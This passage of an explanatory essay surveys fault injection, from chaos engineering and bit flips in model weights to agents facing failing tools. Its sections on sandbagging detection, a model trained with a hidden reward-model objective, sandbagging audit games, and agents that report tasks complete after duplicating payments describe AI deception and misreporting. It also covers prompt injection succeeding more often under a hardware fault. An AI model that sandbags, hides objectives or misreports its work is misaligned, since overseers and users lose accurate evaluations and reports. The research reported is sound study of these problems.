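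Before the full exercise, Meta practised on regions not yet in use, copies of live regions and then its smallest live regions. But the drills have mostly tested storage and databases, and Meta is still extending them to regions that serve live users. They also cut off only one region at a time, so they don't test an outage like the one in 2021, when every data centre lost its connections at once.

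The AWS outage of October 2025 had a long second phase that resembles a metastable failure, though AWS called it "congestive collapse". Engineers had fixed the original cause by 2:25 am by restoring the database's missing addresses, but the server-management program was still stuck in a loop of timeouts and renewals. They began the remedy that worked at 4:14, and the program recovered by 5:28.

The backlog then delayed the network settings that new machines need. Automatic health checks tested some of these machines before their settings arrived, so the results alternated between healthy and failing. These changing results overloaded the checking system, which triggered an automatic failover that took working capacity out of service. Engineers turned the failover off at 9:36. This was the reverse of a gray failure, because the monitoring reported faults in equipment that worked.

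AWS's account describes no earlier drill of this recovery. According to the account, AWS planned to add tests of the server-management program's recovery process to its "existing scale testing". AWS had no established procedure for recovering from the collapse, which also suggests that nobody had rehearsed it. If so, AWS had tested how this system behaved at large scale but not how it would restart after losing thousands of registrations at once.

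### Counting clean runs

Even many passed experiments don't prove that a system won't fail. Surgeons face a similar problem when an operation has not yet gone badly wrong. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended a simple rule for this in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. If none of *n* cases had a bad outcome, and *n* is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the risk is about 3/*n*.

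The rule follows from multiplying probabilities. If each trial fails with probability *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

*(1 − p)^n = 0.05*

*n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3*

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 300 clean trials, the limit is 1%. A system that fails one time in a hundred has about a 5% chance of passing all 300.

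That is a weak guarantee for a service with millions of users. To bring the limit down to one in 10,000, a team would need 30,000 clean trials. Under ChAP's restrictions, the team could run at most five half-hour experiments at a time, each on 1% of users, between 9am and 5pm. At 80 experiments a day, the trials would take 375 working days, and by then most of them would have tested versions of the system no longer in use.

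The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble the situations the system will face later. Chaos experiments seldom meet either condition. If a team repeats an experiment 300 times with the same settings and similar traffic, it has mostly tested the same thing 300 times. In the database experiment above, a team could repeatedly cut the processor for nine seconds, see a recovery each time, and learn very little about a cut of ten seconds. Counting requests instead of experiments doesn't help, because a million requests in one experiment share the same servers, code and load, and can all succeed or fail for the same reason.

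The trials are not a random sample of the problems a system will face either. Engineers choose faults they expect the system to survive, Monocle leaves out experiments it classifies as unsafe, and ChAP does not run experiments at night, on weekends or during regional failovers. These precautions are sensible, but they exclude many of the conditions in which an outage is likely. The 3/*n* limit is therefore best applied only to the injected fault under the conditions tested.

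### Do chaos experiments reduce outages?

There is much better published evidence that these experiments find faults than that they prevent outages. Alvaro and Tymon wrote that chaos engineering and Jepsen had both proved effective at finding bugs, and results such as the 11 critical failures at Netflix and the 89 confirmed vulnerabilities at Huawei support this. Basiri and colleagues concluded that Netflix's experiments had found weaknesses that "could lead to outages if left untreated". This is plausible, but some of those weaknesses might never have caused an outage, and engineers might have found others without the experiments.

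Company accounts of real emergencies come closer to answering the question. Facebook's restart went well after years of drills, and Cloudflare's second power loss went far better than its first, though partly because of its rebuilding work. Surveys have a similar weakness. If companies that run chaos experiments reported fewer outages, it might be because they also have more money and more reliability engineers. Combining many such reports would not remove that bias.

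None of the accounts from Netflix, Google, Facebook, Cloudflare or Huawei contains a controlled comparison, which would randomly assign similar services to have chaos experiments or not and then count their outages. ChAP compares users exposed to a particular fault with a control group spared that fault. This can show whether the fault hurts viewers, but not whether running ChAP makes outages rarer.

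Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose that a service has one serious outage every five years on average, and that chaos experiments would halve this. For the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, the number of services needed in each group for a year is roughly

*(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 + 0.1) / (0.2 − 0.1)² ≈ 235*

A few companies have that many services. But the services depend on one another, so an outage in one group would spread to the other, and a repair in one group would protect both. Randomly assigning whole companies to the groups would avoid this, but hundreds of them seem unlikely to agree to take part.

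### The case for simpler tests

Even if chaos experiments do prevent outages, simpler methods might prevent many of the same ones. The best evidence comes from Yuan and colleagues, who traced 92% of the catastrophic failures in their sample to bad error handling. Simple tests could have caught 58% of the catastrophic failures. In 35%, the error handler was obviously wrong, and in another 23%, almost any test that ran the handler would have revealed the mistake.

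The researchers turned the obvious mistakes into three rules and wrote Aspirator, a program that checks code for these mistakes without running it. Because Aspirator never touches a running system, it has no blast radius. It found 121 new bugs and 379 bad practices in nine widely used systems, and developers had fixed or confirmed 143 of these when the paper appeared. The researchers estimated that Aspirator could have prevented over 30% of the catastrophic failures.

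Developers had already tested the systems in the study with random error injection, yet these faults remained. One reason may be that a random injector rarely produces the necessary events in the right order. But the developers also used unit tests, which take less effort, and had not written them for the code that contained these faults.

If the 48 catastrophic failures are treated as a simple random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the 92% figure runs from about 80% to 97%. A bigger limitation is that Yuan and colleagues took the failures from the bug trackers of five data systems and deliberately left out the discussion forums where users are more likely to report configuration mistakes. A fault in how a company connects its data centres, like those at Cloudflare and Facebook, would not appear in such a sample, so the study cannot show what share of a company's outages simple tests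 would prevent.

The main reply, from Alvaro and Tymon, is that delays are difficult to test. A program that has received no response cannot tell whether the response is late or will never come. How long it should wait depends on the whole application, so a system built entirely from well-tested parts may still not tolerate faults. For example, retries can keep a server overloaded even when neither the client nor the server has a bug in the usual sense.

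Zhang, Morin and colleagues (2018), in *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling*, added that test environments are usually smaller than the live system and receive artificial requests, which can hide defects. Their tool, ChaosMachine, raises exceptions inside a running Java program to see how each error handler responds. Of 339 handlers in three large open-source applications, it classed 18 as resilient and put 34 in the weakest class, where developers would struggle to trace a failure back to the handler. A handler counted as resilient only if the program behaved as if no exception had occurred, so a fallback that showed users something different but acceptable did not qualify.

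These results support Yuan and colleagues almost as much as they support the reply, because the researchers used realistic traffic on their own installations, and a developer could raise many of the same exceptions before release. The two sides are mostly discussing different faults.

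## What does injecting faults inside a trained model reveal?

The faults described so far were in code, settings and arrangements that people had made. A trained model can also have faults in the numbers that make it up, and these can arise in three ways. A hardware fault can corrupt a number, for example when cosmic radiation disturbs a memory chip. Training can produce an unwanted behaviour, called a learned flaw, even when every chip works perfectly. Researchers can also plant a flaw on purpose, usually to test whether other people's inspection methods will detect it. A model that keeps working after a memory error may still have learned flaws.

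### What a flipped bit does to a number

A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, sit in memory as rows of bits. Many models store each weight in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which uses one bit for the sign, eight for an exponent and seven for a fraction. The value is

*(−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × (1 + fraction / 128)*

The number 0.5 has a sign of 0, an exponent of 126 and a fraction of 0. A fault that flips a single bit can have very different effects depending on the bit.

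| Flipped bit | 0.5 becomes |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.504 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 2.7 × 10^−20 |
| Highest exponent bit | 1.7 × 10^38 |

*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule for the exponent. If its bits are numbered from 0 to 7, starting with the lowest, flipping bit *j* from 0 to 1 multiplies the value by 2^(2^*j*), and flipping it from 1 to 0 divides the value by the same amount, provided the result is still a finite number. For the highest bit, the factor is 2^128. Every number between −2 and 2 has a 0 there, and nearly all weights fall in this range, so flipping that bit is usually disastrous. The float16 format has only five exponent bits, so its worst flip turns 0.5 into 32,768.

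### Why most flips do nothing

Researchers injected faults like these into neural networks before large language models were common. Two early tools, TensorFI (2018) and PyTorchFI (2020), corrupt values in models built with the standard programming libraries TensorFlow and PyTorch. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) did the same to language models with a tool called LLMFI. They tested three open models on 13 tasks, flipping one bit per trial in either a weight or an activation (an intermediate result the model calculates on the way to its answer).

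Averaged over the three models, accuracy fell by at most about five percentage points on any task. Almost all the serious damage came from flips in the highest exponent bit. With that bit flipped, a model called Phi answered 63% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with at least 80% when the flip was in any other position.

A small error rarely changes which word gets the highest score, and the user sees only that word. Later layers of the model also rescale their inputs, which shrinks many errors. Flips in the last three or four layers did more harm because few layers remained to correct them. In a multiple-choice test, the first word the model generates determines its answer, so a later flip cannot change the result. Some models are divided into "experts", of which only a few work on any given input. A corrupted weight in an idle expert has no effect on that input, just as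 a bug in an error handler has no effect until the handler runs.

Huang and colleagues used their results to design a check in which the model generates its first word twice and starts again if the two differ. The check caught 82% of the harmful faults in the early stages of a reply and delayed the first word by only 3.4%. Most of the faults it missed had corrupted the model's stored copy of the conversation. Both attempts used that copy, so they produced the same wrong word.

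An average over many trials can hide rare collapses in a model's performance. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes 500 trials on a small language model. Each trial flipped about three in every 10,000 of the weight bits under test. Most trials left the model close to normal, but in 26 (5.2%) its ability to predict text collapsed. The researchers traced some of these collapses to a single bit that could cause the collapse alone. An engineer who ran only 20 such trials would have about a one-in-three chance of seeing no collapse.

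### Random and guided injection in self-driving software

When so few faults matter, injecting them at random wastes most of the effort, as it does in networks of services. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, tried to predict the dangerous ones. Their tool, DriveFI, tested driving software from NVIDIA and Baidu in a simulator. It uses a simple measure of safety:

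*safety margin = distance the car can travel without a collision − distance it needs to stop*

A fault is critical if the margin is positive before it and zero or negative after it. DriveFI predicts which faults are critical using a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how the parts of the software affect one another, and simulates only those faults. In one example, a car is driving on a motorway at 33.5 metres per second when another driver changes lanes, which cuts the margin from 20 metres to 2. DriveFI then raises the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6, and the car can no longer stop in time. The same fault might have been harmless with a 20-metre margin.

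Simulating all 98,400 possible faults on the team's list would have taken 615 days. DriveFI picked out 561 as critical in under four hours, and 460 of these (82%) created a hazard in the simulator. Another 5,000 random injections, run over several weeks, produced no hazards. The driving software recalculates its commands many times a second and combines several sensors, so it usually corrected a random error before the car could respond.

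This comparison is not entirely fair. If 460 of the 98,400 faults were hazardous, 5,000 random picks from the list should have included about 23 of them, or about eight if the list covers only one of the three driving scenarios. The random injections found none, presumably because many were milder faults of a different kind, such as a flipped bit in the graphics processor. DriveFI instead set the software's outputs to extreme values, such as full throttle, so its success comes partly from the kinds of faults it injected and partly from when it injected them.

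Later work has injected faults into the weights themselves. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, flipped two bits at a time in the neural network of OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. There are about 53 billion ways to choose the two bits.

| Choice of bits | Choice of moment | Runs with unsafe following distance | Runs with lane departure |
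|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | – | 0% | 1% |
| Random | Random | 0.5% | 1% |
| Guided | Random | 31% | 68% |
| Guided | Guided | 42% | 76% |

Choosing the right bits mattered far more than choosing the right moment. But the random trials flipped only sign bits, while the guided search could also flip exponent bits, so the kind of bit may explain some of the gap.

These tests still take a lot of preparation. In *FaultGene*, Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) had a language model write fault tests for driving software running on real hardware, the kind of computer used in cars. They estimated that this cut preparation time by a factor of 72. The generated tests reproduced the main trends from tests engineers wrote by hand.

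### A corrupted model working as an agent

An agent can see the result of a bad action and try again, so a wrong output doesn't always make the task fail. Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* with 6,814 runs, injecting a fault in more than 4,300 of them. Modern graphics processors (GPUs), which run most language models, can usually repair a single flipped bit in memory, so the researchers flipped two bits in one randomly chosen weight and left it corrupted for the whole task.

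In a test with smart-home commands, accuracy fell only from 75.6% to 71.4%, but the model's output grew by 51%. Almost all of the extra text came from runs in which the model repeated one token (a word or piece of a word) until it reached the length limit. In a second test, agents could take several steps, but they never recovered from this repetition. They recovered from malformed tool calls in up to 26% of the affected runs, by noticing that nothing had happened or by rereading the tool's instructions.

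A few faults produced silent failures. The agent stayed fluent and its actions had the right format, but it misread a number or changed a transaction for no good reason. Checking the format of a tool call would not catch these failures.

One fault also made the agent easier to hijack through prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data the agent reads. Rubey and colleagues picked a fault that had already caused one such failure and ran the model with that fault on the entire benchmark. Attacks succeeded 43% of the time instead of 31%, and 92% instead of 57% in tasks that used the messaging program Slack. The agent did its ordinary tasks as well as before, so testing only those would have missed the problem. Looking only at the average over all the random faults would also have missed it, because the average success rate of attacks on this model only went from 32.7% to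 32.5%.

### Silent corruption during training

A hardware fault during training can do lasting harm because the damage becomes part of the model's final weights. Silent data corruption occurs when hardware returns a wrong result without signaling an error.

Most studies simulate hardware faults, but Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, used 15 real machines that a cloud company had withdrawn because they calculated wrongly. The researchers trained identical models side by side on a faulty machine and a healthy one. All the healthy machines produced exactly the same numbers, so any difference had to come from the fault.

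The corruption at each step was small, at worst about 5% of the size of the gradient, the correction that training applies to the weights. The loss, the error score that engineers watch during training, stayed similar on both machines, but the weights drifted apart. When the researchers trained existing models further on particular tasks, most of the faulty machines gave normal results, but on some the loss jumped, and in some cases this ruined the weights.

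Xia and colleagues found one reason why the loss is a poor oracle. They injected errors into different parts of two small models during training, at a much higher rate than real hardware would produce. Errors in most parts caused a large jump in the loss that soon faded. Errors in the "queries" and "keys", the numbers that determine how much attention a model pays to each earlier word, barely disturbed the loss at first but caused the most lasting harm.

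In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) protect a training run by checking for suspicious changes to the weights and repeating the latest training step when they find one. This worked well on models with up to 1.3 billion weights. Such a check could miss errors that leave little trace, so Xia and colleagues instead calculate the queries and keys twice and compare the results. Their full set of protections slowed training by 1.7% to 6.8%.

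The best figures on real corruption come from ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) monitored its training jobs for 35 million GPU-hours. To limit overhead, their system compares the results of calculations that training already performs twice. It found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, only three of which had caused a visible training failure. That is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or one every eight days for a job with 10,000 GPUs. Google's estimate for its Gemini models was similar, at one every week or two.

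In one incident, the lowest exponent bit of a stored number flipped, changing the number from about −0.915 to −1.83. The memory's error correction should have caught this but did not. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from another ByteDance team, had ruled out memory as a source of the corruption it studied because the memory had error correction.

Zheng and colleagues examined 23 defective GPUs. Many were faulty only under particular conditions, and one gave wrong answers only when the input numbers fell within certain ranges. These are dormant hardware faults that particular data activates. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs because they used the wrong data, and 40% of the faults appeared only after about a year of use. To find the faults, the team had to replay the exact training work that had gone wrong and compare each GPU's results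 with those of a healthy one. Recording more of the intermediate results could make a fault harder to detect, since two of the GPUs then made fewer errors, probably because the recording changed the timing.

### How a learned flaw differs from a broken part

ByteDance's engineers could recognise a faulty GPU by comparing its output with the right answer from a healthy one. This comparison can't expose a flaw that a model has learned, because healthy GPUs carry out exactly the calculation that the weights specify and so all produce the same unwanted behaviour. Replacing the hardware doesn't remove the flaw, and a second copy of the model has it too.

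Engineers also cannot switch off a learned flaw the way Chaos Monkey switches off a server. What a model learns is usually spread across many weights, and each weight affects many behaviours. Deleting the weights that contribute to a flaw may damage useful abilities, and more training may remove the flaw only for the inputs in the training examples.

The input that activates a learned flaw can also be very hard to find. For example, researchers can build a password-locked model, which performs badly at some task unless the prompt contains a password. A password of eight random lower-case letters has 26^8, or about 209 billion, possibilities. Lineage-driven fault injection narrowed down even larger searches at Netflix by tracing requests, but a language model is much harder to trace, even though researchers can read every number in it.

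### Adding noise to find hidden abilities

Disturbing the model itself could expose a hidden fault without a search for the input that triggers it. The best-known attempt concerns sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test. Sandbagging matters because developers use test results to argue that a model cannot do something dangerous.

Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, started from the idea that random changes to the weights should make an honest model worse. In a sandbagging model, the same changes might disrupt the underperformance before they destroy the ability behind it, so the score would rise. The researchers added a small random number to each weight they disturbed, at 100 different strengths and with five sets of random numbers, which gave 500 noisy versions of each model. They then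 calculated

*improvement ratio = best score of any noisy version / score without noise*

The fault-injection tests covered models told to answer wrongly, password-locked models, and Mistral Large in a more natural setting. Mistral Large was told to do its best, but it came across a note in which the developers warned that they would not deploy it if it scored too well.

| Model and test | Reason for underperforming | Ratio when performing normally | Ratio when sandbagging |
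|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium, school science | Instructions | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Llama-3-8B, hazardous knowledge | Instructions | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| DeepSeek Math 7B, school maths | Password lock | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral Large, school maths | Developers' note | 1.08 | 1.52 |

In every pair of results, the sandbagging model had the higher ratio. A simple classifier that used only this ratio distinguished sandbagging models from normal ones with 96% accuracy, including on models that were not in its training data.

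Some of the largest ratios are less impressive than they seem. No score can exceed 100%, so a ratio of 10.29 means Phi-3-medium scored below 10% before the noise. Guessing at random among four options would score 25%, so noise that only scrambled the model's deliberately wrong answers would have more than doubled its score without revealing any knowledge of science. This objection does not apply to the maths results, because a model is very unlikely to guess those answers correctly. But the result for Mistral Large comes from a single measurement.

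An inspector would also have only the suspect model, with no normal version to compare it with, so they would need a fixed cut-off for the ratio. The margin for error can be small. Llama-3-8B's ratio reached 1.14 on school maths when performing normally, and only 1.18 on hazardous knowledge when sandbagging.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) later tried noise injection on models whose makers wanted to avoid detection, and found it unreliable. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that editing a model's activations at a particular place while it runs recovered hidden abilities better than noise did, and about as well as further training. An edit worked out on one set of questions also worked on another. This suggests that a planted flaw can depend on a fairly localised switch, even if the ability it hides is spread through the model.

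A detector based on the same measurements can also identify sandbagging. It still worked when the questions changed, but not when the model underperformed through a different mechanism. This is a serious limitation because nobody knows in advance what mechanism a natural case would involve.

Changing the input is easier because it does not require access to the weights. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) shuffles the answers in multiple-choice questions. A model that chooses by content should follow the correct answer to its new position, but models instructed to underperform tended to favour certain positions. This pattern is a useful clue, though a model that hid its ability more carefully might not show it.

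### Planting flaws to test the inspectors

Programmers have long planted bugs to measure how well their testing works. Suppose they plant 20 bugs, and the testers find 15 of them and six natural bugs. The testers have found three quarters of the planted bugs, so if they also found three quarters of the natural ones, there were eight natural bugs and two remain. This estimate assumes natural bugs are as easy to find as planted ones.

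Anthropic published a blind test of this kind on a language model in March 2025. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to seek high marks from reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, even when this made its answers worse for users. The training data included documents they had invented about supposed quirks in the scoring, such as higher marks for recipes that contain chocolate. Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that could examine the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, failed.

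This shows that the task is possible with enough access, but four teams are too few to estimate reliably how often inspectors would succeed. If the teams are treated as a random sample, three successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99%. The training data also contained documents describing the quirks, an advantage the teams might not have with a natural flaw. Anthropic later gave the same task to AI agents. A single agent found the flaw in about 13% of its attempts, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to about 42%.

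*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* made the contest harder. A red team of three or four people trained the models, some of which sandbagged, and chose test tasks to defeat the inspectors. A blue team of the same size did not know which models sandbagged or how the red team had trained them. To win, the blue team had to assign every sandbagging model at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and every innocent model no more than 50%. It also had to support each accusation with evidence that a referee rated at least four out of seven for clarity.

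The blue team could not reliably tell the two kinds of model apart. Comparing test scores did not work because the sandbagging models imitated the results of a weaker model, getting the easier questions right and the harder ones wrong. Further training was better at bringing out the hidden abilities, sometimes with a single correct example. But it sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

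Planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Researchers usually add them through brief extra training, and Tice and colleagues cite evidence that this may change a model's existing workings only slightly. A flaw that developed over all of training could be more deeply embedded. The inspectors in these exercises also knew there might be flaws to find. But the red team worked hard to hide its flaws, whereas a natural flaw may not be hidden. If a method misses planted flaws, that is a good reason not to trust it with natural ones, but a method that finds them still needs to be tested on flaws that arose in other ways.

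## How do AI agents behave when their tools fail?

An agent whose model is in perfect order can still fail because of its tools. To test how agents cope, researchers use much the same method as FIT, Netflix's fault injector. They put a layer of software between the agent and its tools, which passes most calls through and interferes with a few. It can return a timeout, a notice that the agent has made too many requests, a reply with some of the data missing, an out-of-date value, or data in a changed format. Neither the agent nor the tool needs any modification. (A similar layer can tamper with the model's own replies or with messages between agents, but in these experiments both arrive intact.)

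### One booking, with and without a fault

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) gives agents tasks such as booking the cheapest flight from London to Paris for a passenger named Bob. In a clean run, the agent searches for flights and finds two, BA-200 for 500 and AA-500 for 300. It puts AA-500 on hold and confirms the booking. A program then checks the database for a confirmed reservation on AA-500 in Bob's name, rather than relying on the agent's account of what it did.

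Now suppose the layer interferes with one call. If the search times out, the agent gets an error message, searches again and finishes as before. If the layer drops AA-500 from the search results, the agent books BA-200. Every call has succeeded, so the agent has no sign of a problem, but Bob has paid 200 too much and the run fails the check. If the confirmation times out, the agent can't tell whether the booking went through, and trying again may leave Bob with two seats.

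ReliabilityBench does not test that last case. Its timeouts replace the call, so the tool never runs and trying again is always safe.

### Early results from older models

ReliabilityBench tests whether an agent succeeds every time it attempts the same task, and whether it copes with reworded requests and with faults. It combines these in *R(k, ε, λ)*, the chance that the agent succeeds in all *k* attempts when the rewording has strength *ε* and the faults have strength *λ*. Even without rewording or faults, an agent that succeeds in 90% of independent attempts succeeds twice in a row only 81% of the time, and eight times in a row only 43%.

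Gupta ran 1,280 episodes on 20 tasks with two models from 2024, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. Each agent attempted each task twice under each set of conditions. In the faulted runs, a fault-injection layer interfered with about one call in six. Rewording the requests cut Gemini's success rate from 96.9% to 88.1%. Gupta then compared faults by injecting one kind at a time. Agents succeeded in 79 of 80 episodes with timeouts, 78 with truncated replies and 75 with limits on the number of requests. These differences are too small to rank the faults, though Gupta concluded that request limits do the most damage because agents sometimes gave up when they should have waited.

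Gupta also claimed that simpler agents recover better. ReAct agents, which alternate between reasoning and calling tools, recovered from 38 of 47 faults (81%). Reflexion agents, which also write themselves a critique after a failure, recovered from 35 of 52 (67%). If the two designs are equally good, the best estimate of their shared recovery rate is 73 out of 99, or 74%. The gap between them, divided by its standard error, is then

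*(0.809 − 0.673) / √(0.737 × 0.263 × (1/47 + 1/52)) ≈ 1.53*

Chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about 13% of the time, so the claim is unproven. The evidence is probably even weaker than that, because the calculation treats every fault as independent when several can occur in the same episode.

*ChaosLLM* (Iannillo, 2025) describes a smaller experiment that gave an early sign of what later studies would find. It tested GPT-4, a smaller version of GPT-4, and o3 in 225 runs on five simple problems, such as splitting a restaurant bill. Slow tool replies did no harm in any of 45 runs. When a tool never replied, 28 of 45 runs reached the one-minute limit, and in the successful runs the model worked out the answer without calling that tool. Agents coped with obviously garbled results in 37 of 45 runs. But when the injected fault changed a result only slightly, they gave a wrong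 answer with no sign of doubt in 24 of 45 runs (the paper's text gives 26, but its table adds up to 24).

### Error messages and plausible wrong data

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) introduces a program of the same name that makes the comparison between clean and faulted runs more exact. The program first runs the agent on a task without faults and stores every reply from the tools. It then repeats the task with the stored replies, changing exactly one. If the agent makes a call that it didn't make in the first run, the call goes to the real tool. A developer can then add a fix and run the task a third time with the same fault to see whether the fix works.

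Mazumder and Lia tested five agents on 120 scenarios, ten for each of twelve faults. The agents were built on four models, most of them fairly old. To pass, an agent generally had to point out the problem or ignore the bad content, and not make up an answer.

| Family | Faults | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Tool errors | Timeout, server error, refused permission, renamed field | 184 of 200 (92%) |
| Poor data | Stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty result | 95 of 200 (48%) |
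| Attacks | Hidden instructions in a reply or a tool's description, false claims, attempts to steal data | 184 of 200 (92%) |

In one scenario, the user wanted India's latest population figure. The layer replaced the current figure, about 1.43 billion, with 1.21 billion from the 2011 census. Three of the five agents reported the old figure as current. The other two noticed the year in the reply and gave a recent United Nations figure.

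A tool failure is easy to detect when the tool returns an error message, because the agent only has to read it. To notice a wrong value, the agent needs something to compare it with, such as a date, an earlier result or a fact it already knows. It also has to think of checking the value in the middle of a task, even though the reply has the format it expected. Sometimes the agent has nothing to compare the reply with. For example, if a list of flights omits AA-500, the agent cannot deduce that AA-500 exists. Some of these failures therefore come from missing information, and a careful person would miss them too.

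The same difference limits what simple fixes can do. When Mazumder and Lia added automatic retries to their weakest agent, which used Llama 3.3 70B, its score on timeouts rose from 3 out of 10 to 10. Its score on stale data did not improve, going from 4 to 3, because a stale value doesn't trigger a retry. Retries also raised its score on refused permission from 3 to 10, but this looks like an artefact of the test. The injected refusal affects only one call, so a second attempt succeeds, whereas a real service would normally refuse again.

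Agents also raise false alarms, which can make them look more watchful than they are. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, allowed for this in 1,920 trials, in which six models attempted 24 tasks of several steps each. The layer injected at most one fault per trial. A language model read what the agent wrote next and judged whether the agent had treated the reply as a problem. (It agreed with a human on 86% of a sample.) Agents did so in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value, such as a number that the layer had changed by 20% to 60%. But they also did so in 26.8% of trials where the call had worked. If false alarms are equally common when the data is wrong, the share of wrong values that agents really noticed is nearer to

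*(58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8) ≈ 44%*

Kraishan measured recovery by checking whether a faulted run left the database in the same state as a clean run by the same model. Two clean runs matched only 63.3% of the time, so a developer who compared one clean run with one faulted run would often blame the fault for ordinary variation. Only the complete loss of a tool clearly reduced the match rate, to 39.9%. When tools returned wrong values, the rate was 60.4%, but this can understate the harm, because an agent that reads a wrong number may mislead the user without changing anything in the database.

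In the three model families that Kraishan tested, the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, detected faults less often than the ordinary versions, by 9.3 percentage points. They changed their next action 10.4 points more often but recovered about equally often.

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, looked at how long a fault lasts as well as how visible it is. They tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on ToolMaze, their benchmark of 400 tasks. An agent counted as recovering if it retried successfully, found another route or, where no other route existed, stopped and explained why.

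| | Recovery from a temporary fault | Recovery from a permanent fault |
|---|---|---|
| Error message | 81% | 38% |
| Plausible wrong data | 28% | 18% |

These averages come from runs in which the prompt warned agents that tools might fail and described ways to recover. The warning made a large difference to some models. When a tool temporarily returned wrong data, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 43% of tasks with the warning and 7% without it, compared with 71% when nothing went wrong. In Kraishan's test, a single line asking two Claude models to check each result had no measurable effect. Perhaps the longer prompt worked better because it also explained what to do about a bad result.

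Larger models alone may not solve the problem. Among the six open models in Zhu and colleagues' study, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of about 18 percentage points in success without faults, but only 5 in recovery. With only six models, this is a rough trend at best.

Tools also commonly return plausible but incomplete data outside the laboratory. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of real scientific tools, traced many failures to interfaces that returned only part of the underlying data, omitting fields or pages, for example, rather than to outages. Visible errors are a poor guide to which runs have failed. In *FrontierChallenge* (2026), a benchmark of scientific work, the coding agent Claude Code encountered at least one tool error in 94% of the runs that passed and 81% of those that did not.

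### Retries that repeat an action

Retrying a payment is riskier than retrying a search because it can lose money, not just a little time. If the reply to a payment request is lost, the agent sees only a timeout and can't tell whether the money has left the account. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes three possible mistakes. The agent can send the request again and pay the invoice twice, wrongly assume that the payment went through and leave the invoice unpaid, or ask for a refund to be safe and get money back for a payment that never happened.

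An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Marking a support ticket as closed is idempotent, but making a payment usually isn't. A service can make payments safe to repeat by accepting an idempotency key, a unique label that the client attaches to its request. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the original result instead of paying again.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested how often agents repeat actions by accident. Nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, worked with six simulated services that recorded every action they carried out. The agents had instructions to do everything exactly once. The six strongest models did very well on one fault and badly on two others.

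| Fault | Episodes with a repeated action |
|---|---|
| The service acted, but its reply went missing | 0.5% |
| The request timed out, and the service acted on it 90 seconds later | 56% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% |

When the reply was lost, the models checked whether the action had happened before trying again. But when the request was delayed, this check found nothing because the service had not acted yet, so the agent sent a second request and the service eventually carried out both.

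Li proved that checking alone cannot solve this, because the agent sees the same thing whether a request has vanished or has yet to take effect. To always complete its task after a request vanishes, an agent must resend the request at some point, so it will also resend any request delayed beyond that point. Waiting before checking works if the delay has a known limit. But when Li used random delays of between 40 seconds and two hours, a rule that waited an hour got only 84% of episodes right.

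The 74% reflects the design of the services much more than the behavior of the models. When the network delivers a request twice, the agent sees an ordinary success message, so it can prevent the duplicate only by sending a key in advance. In the test, only two of the eleven kinds of action that were unsafe to repeat accepted a key. When Li changed the services so that all eleven accepted one, agents used keys in 98% of episodes and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates all came from agents that left the key off their first attempt or made up a new one for the retry.

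Agents also reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes in which they had caused a duplicate, so a person reading the report would not have known to check. The strongest models repeated actions less often when they had no way to check the outcome (13%) than when they had one (about 30%). When they could not check, they usually asked a human operator, who could find out what had happened.

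The automatic retries that helped so much in AgentCheck are dangerous for such actions. In Li's tests, the share of episodes without a mistake fell from 72% to 50% when a layer resent failed requests before the model saw the error.

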